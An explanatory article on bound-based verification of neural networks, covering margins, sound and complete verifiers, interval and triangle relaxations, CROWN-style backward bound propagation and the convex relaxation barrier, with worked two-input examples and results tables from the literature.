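# When bound-based verification of neural networks gives a conclusive answer

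## What does a neural network verifier try to prove, and what can it answer?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Much of the interest in it comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies even though they differ from an ordinary image by changes too small for a person to notice. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, recall Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Testing cannot rule out adversarial examples because a tester can try only some of the effectively infinite number of images close to any one photograph.

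A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. Computing a network's worst output over a set of inputs is slow, so the fastest verifiers instead compute a bound, which is a number that the worst output is guaranteed not to fall below. This bound is sometimes, but not always, enough to give a conclusive answer.

### Networks, input sets and properties

Most verifiers handle feed-forward networks, in which data pass through a sequence of layers and never loop back. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the computation in layer i as

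zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Here z₀ is the input, and the matrix Wᵢ and vector bᵢ contain the trained network's weights and biases. The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. In a ReLU network, σ(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In a classifier, it produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's output label.

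The ReLU is the only nonlinear step. If no ReLU's input changed sign within the input set, the network would be a single linear function there, and finding its lowest value would be routine. The neurons whose inputs do change sign make the problem difficult.

The standard input set is a box around one image x₀. It contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a radius ε, so it has as many dimensions as the image has pixels (784 for MNIST's handwritten digits). A property is a claim that the network's output meets some condition for every input in the set. The usual example is robustness, which means that every image in the box gets the same label as x₀.

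Properties can also concern inputs other than images. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the speed and course of two aircraft and score five possible advisories. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The field's annual competition now covers a wider range of properties, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In one benchmark, the input set is the smallest box that contains the numerical encodings of many rewordings of a sentence. Another concerns controllers' safety certificates, which must hold over the controlled system's whole state space.

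### One number decides the property

All these claims come down to the sign of a single number. Take robustness, and let c be the correct class. The condition is that the score of c exceeds every other score. Subtract each rival's score from the score of c and keep the smallest difference:

m(x) = min over j ≠ c of (score of c at x − score of j at x).

This is the margin at x. It is positive exactly when class c scores higher than every other class. Let m* be the lowest margin in the input set. If m* is positive, every input in the set has a positive margin and the property is true. If m* is negative, the input that attains it violates the property. Some authors count a minimum of exactly zero as a pass, but here the margin must be positive.

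Bunel and colleagues show that any combination of linear conditions using "and" and "or" can be written as a few additional layers with a single output. A condition of the form "this weighted sum of outputs exceeds b" becomes an extra neuron that computes its margin, the sum minus b. We take the minimum of the margins to require all the conditions, or the maximum to require at least one. A ReLU network can compute both because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

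The properties checked on the aircraft networks take both forms. The networks select the advisory with the lowest score, so "always clear of conflict" is an "and": this advisory must score below all four others. Katz and colleagues also proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. That is an "or", because at least one other advisory must score lower.

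### What a bound shows and what an input shows

Finding m* exactly is hard in general, but a verifier needs only its sign, and it can get at the sign from two directions. A bounding method gives a number L that is certainly no greater than m*. Running the network on any particular input x in the set gives a margin m(x) that is certainly no less than m*. So

L ≤ m* ≤ m(x).

If L is positive, so is m*, and the property is true. If m(x) is negative, so is m*, and x is a counterexample. Neither case requires knowing the exact value of m*. If L is negative and no input with a negative margin has been found, m* may be positive or negative. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write in *Fast and Complete* that "No conclusion can be drawn" when the bound is negative.

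Bunel and colleagues give a toy example of a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. One hidden neuron computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = −a − b. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 4. Adding the two worst cases gives y ≥ −8. This bound is correct but loose. The true minimum is −4, because the neurons' inputs are negatives of each other and so the two outputs are never both positive.

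Bunel and colleagues try to prove that y > −5. The margin is then y + 5, with L = −3 and m* = 1. The property is true, but the bound L is too low to prove it. Changing the threshold gives the other two cases. In the lines below, each tick is one unit of margin, and x marks the margin at the input (1.5, 1.5).

```
Property y > -9: the bound proves it
                            L               m*
+---+---+---+---+---+---0---+---+---+---+---+---+

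Property y > -5: true, but the bound leaves it open
            L               m*
+---+---+---+---+---+---0---+---+---+---+---+---+

Property y > -2: false, and one input refutes it
L               m*  x
+---+---+---+---+---+---0---+---+---+---+---+---+
```

L is negative on both the second and third lines, although one property is true and the other false. The input x distinguishes the two cases, and it can be any input in the set that gives a value below zero, not necessarily the worst one.

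A verifier can return three answers: verified (it has a proof), falsified (it has a counterexample) or unknown, which includes running out of time. A run is conclusive if it returns either of the first two. In many tools, the query is whether a counterexample exists, so "sat" (satisfiable) means falsified and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means verified.

Some programs report "unknown" results as "falsified", which causes confusion. Liu and colleagues warn that a solver that over-estimates the set of reachable outputs may return "violated" for a property that holds. Similarly, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a robust input as "verified as non-robust" by the looser of two verifiers. That verifier proved nothing about the input because its bound was too low, and a better bound gives the opposite label.

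### Why an attack cannot finish the job

An adversarial attack, most often projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for counterexamples with little compute. PGD starts at a point in the box, computes which small change lowers the margin fastest, takes a step that way, moves the point back into the box if it has left, and repeats. If the margin drops below zero, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that one input. When tools disagree, the competition's rules therefore require the tool that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample.

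If PGD finds no counterexample, the property may still be false, because PGD follows the slope downhill and can stop at a low point that is not the lowest. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes training networks so that attacks miss counterexamples planted in advance.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how many vulnerable images attacks miss and how many robust images bounds fail to certify. They trained MNIST classifiers of one architecture, each for a different perturbation radius, and ran an exact solver to completion on every test image. The table gives shares of the test set, and the vulnerable images include those that the network misclassifies without any change.

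| Radius ε | PGD finds a counterexample | Not robust (exact answer) | Earlier bound gives no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At radius 0.1, the attack and the earlier bound together left 1.71% of the images undecided, and the exact solver showed that most of these were robust. At radius 0.4, they left 23.27% undecided, and roughly two in five of these were not robust. Assuming that undecided images were robust would therefore have been tolerable for the first network but not for the last.

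Even a more thorough search cannot prove that a property holds, because sampled outputs give only an upper bound on m* and a proof needs a lower bound. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, samples inputs widely, refines the most promising ones, and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

### Sound, complete and conclusive

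A verifier is sound if it answers "verified" only for true properties. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property in the class it handles. Soundness requires L to be a true lower bound, but rounding errors can make the computed L too high. A sound verifier can still be useless, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

Completeness is a property of a verification method, and it does not determine whether a particular run is conclusive. An incomplete verifier gives a conclusive answer whenever its bound is positive. A complete verifier can fail to answer because, as Tjeng and colleagues note, it resolves only a fraction of its queries under a time limit.

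Readers of the literature need some care here, because the same words have several meanings. PGD is a good test case:

- Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. An attack that returns "true" whenever it finds nothing is then complete but not sound.
- Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, apply the words to the search for counterexamples. PGD is sound, since the counterexamples it finds are real, but not complete, since it can miss some.
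- Bunel and colleagues sort methods into unsound, incomplete and complete, and a method that can only refute properties, as PGD does, counts as unsound.

The disagreement comes from two meanings of soundness, which *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) distinguishes as soundness for testing and soundness for proving. In both traditions a sound tool's "yes" is trustworthy, but testers ask whether the program has a bug and provers ask whether it is correct.

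A second disagreement concerns how much a complete verifier must compute. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls a verifier complete only if it can compute exact bounds on the output. By that standard, a program that stops as soon as L is positive would not obviously qualify, even if it decided every property it was given. The definition in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires only a proof or a counterexample in finite time. This definition is more useful for bound-based verification, which saves computation by not computing m*.

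### Exact solvers and relaxed verifiers

The early complete verifiers treated the network as a set of constraints and passed them to general-purpose solvers. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. A naive SMT encoding treats each ReLU as either on or off, which could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases for an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It allows ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair fails.

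Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some variables may take only whole values. Suppose a ReLU has input x between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and output y. They add a variable a that is either 0 or 1 and impose

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = x when a = 1, so they describe the ReLU exactly. A neuron whose input has the same sign over the whole box doesn't need the variable a. In the classifier for radius 0.1 in the table above, an average of about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs needed one, which is largely why the exact solver could finish.

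Relaxed verifiers are faster than exact ones but less precise. They replace each ReLU with linear bounds and carry those bounds through the network, which takes an amount of computation comparable to running it. The resulting bounds are loose, especially on networks that were not trained for this method. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified radius was less than half the true one.

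Branch and bound combines the two families. It divides a problem into cases, applies a relaxed verifier to each, and divides again wherever the bound is still negative. Bunel and colleagues showed that earlier SMT and mixed-integer verifiers are special cases of this scheme. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) states that the relaxed verifier is more likely to give a definite answer on a part of the problem than on the whole.

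The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how much splitting a problem into cases helps. Its organisers entered a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, which runs PGD, then computes bounds without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the property. On the main track it falsified 1,007 properties and verified 544. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, falsified 1,182 and verified 1,982. SuperSimple's attack therefore falsified about 85% as many properties as the winner, but its unsplit bounds verified just over a quarter as many. Splitting does not account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple has results on only 17 benchmarks against the winner's 24, and the winner also uses other refinements.

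## How does relaxing a ReLU replace an exact value with a bound?

A network with two inputs is enough to show how replacing a ReLU with linear bounds turns the exact worst output into a bound:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1.

When x₁ is larger than x₂, the ReLU adds the difference and f equals x₁. Otherwise it adds nothing and f equals x₂. The network therefore computes max(x₁, x₂), whose highest value on this unit square is 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses this example because even the tightest relaxation of individual ReLUs overestimates the network's maximum.

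The properties tested below all have the form "f is below t" for some threshold t. The margin is t − f, so an upper bound U on f gives the lower bound L = t − U on the margin. If U is below t, the property is true.

### The triangle around one ReLU

A ReLU takes an input z and outputs y = max(0, z). An earlier calculation gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z, called the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If l ≥ 0, then y = z over the whole input set, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and one linear equation describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no single linear equation describes it exactly for all z between l and u. In the example, z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the neuron is unstable.

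For an unstable neuron, the relaxation keeps three inequalities. Two of them, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, hold because y is the larger of 0 and z. The third comes from the shape of the graph, which is flat up to z = 0 and then rises. A straight line between the two ends of such a graph never passes below it. The ends are (l, 0) and (u, u), so

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this becomes y ≤ (z + 1)/2. In the drawing, x marks the ReLU, o marks the upper line, and the dots mark other points the inequalities allow.

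```
y
1.00                                    x
0.75                            o   x
0.50                    o   .   x
0.25            o   .   .   x
0.00    x   x   x   x   x

z =    -1               0               1
```

This is the triangle relaxation. Its corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) all lie on the ReLU's graph, so any convex set that contains the graph contains the whole triangle. No convex relaxation of one ReLU, considered alone and with the same l and u, can therefore be smaller. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits the inequalities to Rüdiger Ehlers, who used them in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) to help an exact solver.

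The exact mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues gives the same triangle if its on/off variable a may take any value between 0 and 1, so that the solver no longer has to set the neuron to on or off. The constraints y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) then allow the largest y at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where both reduce to the upper line above.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u·|l|/(u + |l|). This gap depends on both bounds, so a wider input range does not always mean a larger error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron whose input lies between −2 and 18 with one whose input lies between −4 and 4. The first range is more than twice as wide, but its largest gap is 1.8, compared with 2 for the second.

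### Why the bound is sound and why it can be loose

Let m* be the lowest margin among all combinations of input, z and y that the network can produce. The relaxed minimum is the lowest margin among all combinations that satisfy the inequalities. Every combination the network can produce satisfies them, including the one with margin m*, so the relaxed minimum cannot be higher than m*. This holds however many ReLUs the verifier relaxes, and for relaxations cruder than the triangle.

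The relaxed minimum can be lower than m* because the triangle contains points that are not on the ReLU's graph. If the lowest margin occurs at one of these points, the network never performs the computation that produces it. When the relaxation is used to bound f from above, the relaxed maximum is at least the true maximum and may exceed it.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method stores two numbers for each neuron, its lowest and highest possible values, and passes them forward through the network. For a weighted sum, the lowest value is computed from the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The highest value is computed from the opposite ends. For a ReLU, the method applies max(0, ·) to both ends.

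In the example, the steps are:

- z = x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.
- y = ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1.
- f = x₂ + y lies between 0 and 2.

The bound U = 2 is twice the true maximum. As in the toy example of Bunel and colleagues, the two worst cases occur at different inputs, since y is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

Such lost connections can matter a great deal. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates every symbol of the signal by the same unknown angle. If each coordinate has its own interval, the input set also contains signals whose symbols rotate by different angles, which this kind of error cannot cause. Le and colleagues instead put the rotation in front of the network as an additional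 linear layer, so the verifier has to bound only the two numbers that describe the rotation. On their largest network, the median bound on the reconstruction error fell from 0.46 to 0.27. For angles of up to 10 degrees, the number of cases certified as safe rose from 19 to 192.

The errors also build up from layer to layer. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) finds that, in networks that haven't been trained, the tightness of interval bounds falls polynomially with width but exponentially with depth. Training can counteract this. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks to keep their interval bounds tight. On those networks, interval bounds, though crude, verified more than far more elaborate methods had.

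### A linear program over triangles

A linear program finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it exactly. With the triangle in place of the ReLU, the example becomes one. The solver maximises x₂ + y subject to

If two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and a ReLU receives z = x₁ − x₂, then z lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU's exact output is y = max(0, z). The relaxation replaces this equation with three inequalities, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ (z + 1)/2, which allow a range of outputs for each z strictly between −1 and 1. At z = 0, for example, the exact output is 0, but the relaxation allows any y from 0 to 1/2.

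The solution is short enough to find by hand. The last constraint gives

x₂ + y ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

The right-hand side is largest when both inputs are 1, so U = 1.5. The triangle allows this value, with z = 0 and y = 0.5. At (1, 1), the real ReLU outputs 0 and f is 1. The whole error of 0.5 is therefore the gap between the upper line and the ReLU at z = 0.

The result is better than the interval bound because the program keeps the equation z = x₁ − x₂. Raising x₂ now lowers z, which lowers the limit on y. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) note in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that every relaxation they consider except interval bound propagation treats linear layers exactly.

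The drawback is the amount of computation. Constructing the triangle for each ReLU requires that neuron's l and u, and finding the best values means solving two more linear programs per neuron, each of which depends on the triangles in earlier layers. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network can have millions of neurons and so require millions of these programs.

### Propagating linear bounds backwards

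CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids the solver. DeepPoly, which another group published in 2019, is mathematically the same method. Both keep just one lower line and one upper line for each unstable ReLU:

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The lower line is valid for any such α. When z is positive, αz is at most z, and when z is negative, αz is at most 0. The verifier then works from the output back to the input:

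1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last ReLU layer.
2. Replace each ReLU output with one of its two lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line. If its coefficient is negative, use the upper line.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum that defines it, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer, until only the network's inputs remain.
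5. Find the lowest value of the resulting linear expression over the input box.

The rule in step 2 keeps the lower bound sound because it replaces each term in the sum with something no larger. It uses the lower line for a positive multiple of y and the upper line for a negative multiple, which decreases as y increases.

For "f is below t", the margin is t − x₂ − y. The coefficient of y is −1, so the upper line applies:

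t − x₂ − y ≥ t − x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = t − 1/2 − x₁/2 − x₂/2.

Half of the x₂ term cancelled in the last step. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it replaces y with a number before x₂ appears again.

Step 5 needs no search. A linear expression over a box is lowest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the top. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give this closed formula for a general box. If every input may differ from an image x₀ by at most ε, the lowest value of a·x + b is

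a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

In the example, both coefficients are −1/2, so both inputs are set to 1 and the result is t − 1.5. A few lines of arithmetic therefore give U = 1.5, the same bound as the linear program.

Zhang and colleagues report that computing the bounds takes on the order of m²n³ operations for a network of m layers with n neurons each. One backward pass takes about mn³ operations. The other factor of m comes from the hidden layers, because each needs its own backward pass to compute its l and u, with its neurons treated as outputs. In 2018, a network with more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core.

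### Choosing the lower slope

The slope α did not appear in the calculation above because the coefficient of y was negative. A small change to the function brings it in. Let

g = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2.

This is half the distance between x₁ and x₂, so its lowest value is 0. To bound g from below, the verifier needs the lower line, since the coefficient of the ReLU is now positive. That gives

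g ≥ (α − 1/2)(x₁ − x₂).

The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the lowest value of the right-hand side is −|α − 1/2|. This bound is 0 when α = 1/2 and −0.5 when α = 0 or α = 1. The property "g is above −0.1" is true, but the verifier proves it only if α lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

CROWN sets α = 1 when u is at least |l|, and α = 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is linear in α, so it is always smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues compared the two on large classifiers for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. CROWN certified a radius that was on average 19% to 26% larger, and took less than two and a half times as long to compute. But for g, Fast-Lin's rule gives α = 1/2 and an exact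 bound, while CROWN's gives α = 1 and a bound of −0.5. The area depends only on l and u, but the best slope also depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

α-CROWN, the method of Xu and colleagues, therefore adjusts the slopes for each property. It computes the bound, works out how a small change in each α would affect it, moves every α in the direction that improves the bound, and puts back into range any α that has left the interval from 0 to 1. Then it repeats. Every α in that interval gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps and still have a sound bound. If it takes no steps at all, the method reduces to CROWN with whatever slopes it started from.

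Upper bounds also benefit, although the upper line is fixed. LeCates and Wu explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) that an upper bound on the output uses a neuron's lower line wherever the coefficient is negative, and that the best slopes for the upper and lower bounds can differ. Their program stores a separate set of slopes for each bound.

If l and u are fixed, the best choice of slopes gives exactly the bound of the linear program over triangles. For g, that program also gives 0. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear program because it can also adjust the slopes used to compute l and u, which can shrink the triangles. Unlike general linear solvers, α-CROWN runs well on graphics processors. According to LeCates and Wu, the top two tools in each of the two annual competitions before their paper were built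 on α-CROWN.

### Three properties of the example

The table gives the lower bound L on the margin for three thresholds, with the exact lowest margin m* in the last row. The middle row applies to both the linear program and the backward pass, for any slope α.

| Method | Upper bound on f | "f is below 1.6" | "f is below 1.2" | "f is below 0.9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
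| Triangle | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Exact | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The triangle relaxation proves the first property at once. Its bound is 0.5 too high, but still low enough to prove the property. Interval bounds leave the same property undecided.

The second property is true, but neither method proves it. Changing α would not help, because the calculation does not use α. A verifier that stops here returns "unknown". To prove the property, it has to split the problem into cases or use a relaxation that covers more than one neuron at a time.

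The third property is false. A negative bound cannot show this, but running the network on the input (1, 0) does, because f = 0 + ReLU(1) = 1, which is not below 0.9.

The backward pass also gives a candidate counterexample without extra computation: the input at which its linear expression is lowest. Li, Song and Li run the real network on this input whenever the bound fails to prove the property. In the example, the input is (1, 1) and the network outputs 1. For "f is below 1.2", the candidate is therefore spurious, meaning that it violates the property only in the relaxed network. For "f is below 0.9", the output violates the property, and the run ends in "falsified".

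### How errors grow with depth

In the example, l and u were exact, as they always are in the first layer, where each input enters a neuron's sum only once. In later layers, l and u themselves come from a relaxation. If they are too wide, the triangle is too large, and the bounds for the next layer become even wider.

Suppose we add another neuron, h = ReLU(f − 1.2), to the example. Since f never exceeds 1, the new neuron's input is always negative, so h is always 0. The verifier has to derive this from its bounds on f. The table compares three ways to do so.

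| Method for the new neuron's l and u | Method for the final bound | Range found for f − 1.2 | Upper bound on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | −1.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Intervals | Backward pass | −1.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Backward pass | Backward pass | −1.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 |

The true range is −1.2 to −0.2, so the neuron is stable. All three methods classify it as unstable because their bounds on f are above 1.2, and they add a second relaxation error to the first. With the range in the second row, the upper line is h ≤ 0.4f, and f ≤ 1.5 gives 0.6. With the range in the third row, the line is h ≤ 0.2f, and the same bound on f gives 0.3. The final pass is the same in both cases, but only the third method proves that h is below 0.5.

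Verifiers differ in how much computation they use for these intermediate bounds. Luna, the program by LeCates and Wu, first runs intervals through the whole network to find neurons that are certainly stable. It then runs backward passes to tighten the bounds at layers that still have unstable neurons, before bounding the output. It can also skip this tightening, as in the second row of the table, to run faster but less precisely. The time saved may be lost if the verifier goes on to split the problem, since *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that loose intermediate bounds lead to deeper branching and longer runs.

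### The box around each layer

Even with the best slopes and exact values of l and u, the bound in the example stayed at 1.5. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to two sources of looseness. Geometric loss arises when the verifier encloses the possible inputs to a layer of ReLUs in a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when the linear bound over that simpler set is not as tight as it could be. α-CROWN uses a box, with one interval per neuron. The paper shows that for a single layer, α-CROWN with the best slopes has no functional loss, meaning that its linear bound has the same minimum over the box as the ReLU expression it replaces. The remaining looseness therefore comes from the box.

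The example fits this description once the network is written in plain layers, where x₂ passes through a second ReLU that leaves it unchanged because x₂ is never negative. The two ReLUs have inputs z, between −1 and 1, and x₂, between 0 and 1. The box made from these intervals contains the point z = 1, x₂ = 1, which no input in the square can produce because x₁ would have to be 2. The linear bound must still hold at this point, where x₂ + ReLU(z) equals 2, so the constant 1 can't be used as an upper bound, even though it is valid at every point the network can reach.

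When the true set is round, a box around it wastes more space as the number of neurons grows. A ball in n dimensions fits in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the factor is 28. Chiu and colleagues instead pass the previous layer's set through the weights and keep the stretched and tilted shape that results. When the input set is a ball or an ellipsoid, this describes the inputs to the first ReLU layer exactly. Errors from earlier layers still carry over to later ones.

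## Can a tighter relaxation make the bound exact?

For the network that computes max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. By 2019 researchers had published many relaxed verifiers, each a little tighter or faster than the last. Salman and colleagues showed that most of these verifiers had a common limit on how much they could narrow such gaps, and then measured how far that limit was from the exact answer.

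### A common limit

Salman and colleagues' framework covers every method that relaxes a network one layer at a time. These methods keep the linear layers exact, put a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on each activation function, and minimize the margin subject to these bounds. For a ReLU, the tightest such pair of bounds is the triangle, so no method in the framework can give a tighter bound than a linear program over triangles that also uses linear programming to compute every neuron's l and u. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, among others.

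Some verifiers take a different route and solve a dual problem, in which they drop a constraint and charge a price for violating it. The max network shows how this works. Whenever the network really runs, z = x₁ − x₂, so we can add μ(x₁ − x₂ − z) to its output for any price μ without changing anything:

f = [x₂ + μ(x₁ − x₂)] + [ReLU(z) − μz].

If we ignore that z depends on x₁ and x₂, we can maximise the two brackets separately, and the sum of the two maxima is an upper bound on f. For μ between 0 and 1, the first bracket is at most 1. The second is largest at either z = −1, where it equals μ, or z = 1, where it equals 1 − μ. The bound is therefore lowest at μ = 1/2, where it is again 1.5.

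The calculation gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, even though it used the exact ReLU. Once z is free, the second bracket is a linear function of the point (z, ReLU(z)), and a linear function over a triangle is highest at a corner. All three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so maximizing over the graph gives the same value as maximizing over the triangle. Salman and colleagues proved in general that, under mild conditions, the best layer-wise relaxation, its dual, and the dual of the original exact problem all have the same optimum. Dual methods are still convenient, because every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound and the search for better ones can stop at any time.

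### Twenty-two years of computing

Salman and colleagues computed the barrier to find out whether it matters in practice. Using a cluster of 1,000 machines, they solved the linear programs for every neuron and then for the output. The experiments took around 100 million jobs and more than 22 years of processor time.

One experiment on small MNIST networks measured how many test images each method failed to prove robust. It compared the best triangle relaxation with a fast dual method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, a PGD attack, and the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, which was limited to an hour per image. The table covers a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples from PGD, or with Wong and Kolter's relaxation as part of the training objective. All shares include images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

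| Training | Radius ε | PGD finds a counterexample | Exact solver gives no proof | Best triangle relaxation gives no proof | Fast relaxation gives no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

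In the third row, the best possible relaxation proves about 10% more of the test set robust than the fast relaxation does. The exact solver proves at least another 27% robust, even though it ran out of time on many images. No method within the framework can prove the images in that 27% robust.

For networks trained with the relaxation, by contrast, the best relaxation at radius 0.3 falls short of the exact answer by 0.32 percentage points, or 32 images in 10,000. However, the network at that radius is a poor classifier, since it mislabels 39% of unmodified images.

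The other experiment bounded the smallest distortion that changes an image's label, using larger networks, some convolutional and some with nine hidden layers. An attack gives an upper bound on this distortion, and a relaxation gives a lower bound. On MNIST networks trained normally or with PGD, the attack's upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the best relaxed lower bound. For a small convolutional network with normal training, the average bounds were 0.0150 from the fast relaxation, 0.0189 from the best one and 0.0527 from the attack. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained with the relaxation, and between 1.5 and 2 on CIFAR-10.

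These ratios come from only ten images per dataset because they required so much computation. They also overstate the relaxation's error wherever PGD missed a smaller distortion. The comparison with the exact solver avoids this overstatement and supports the same conclusion.

### Relaxations outside the framework

The barrier applies only to methods that relate each ReLU's output to its own input alone. Salman and colleagues pointed out several methods without this restriction.

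One option is to relax several neurons jointly. Mao and colleagues give a minimal example in which two ReLUs receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but at x = 0 each neuron's triangle relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1/2, so the relaxed difference ranges from −1/2 to 1/2. A joint relaxation of both neurons includes the constraint that their outputs are equal, which makes the bounds exact.

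Semidefinite relaxations also account for how neurons interact. For an input z, a ReLU's output y is the only number that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, so the relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every matrix of actual products meets. According to Salman and colleagues, neither this relaxation nor the triangle is always tighter. For instance, the triangle is tighter when a layer has only one neuron. They also saw no clear way to extend the semidefinite method beyond ReLU.

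The third approach, from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), still handles one ReLU at a time, but it relates the neuron's output to the individual values that enter its weighted sum instead of to the sum alone. If those values range over a box, the paper gives the convex hull of all true combinations of inputs and output. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation of the same combinations can be tighter.

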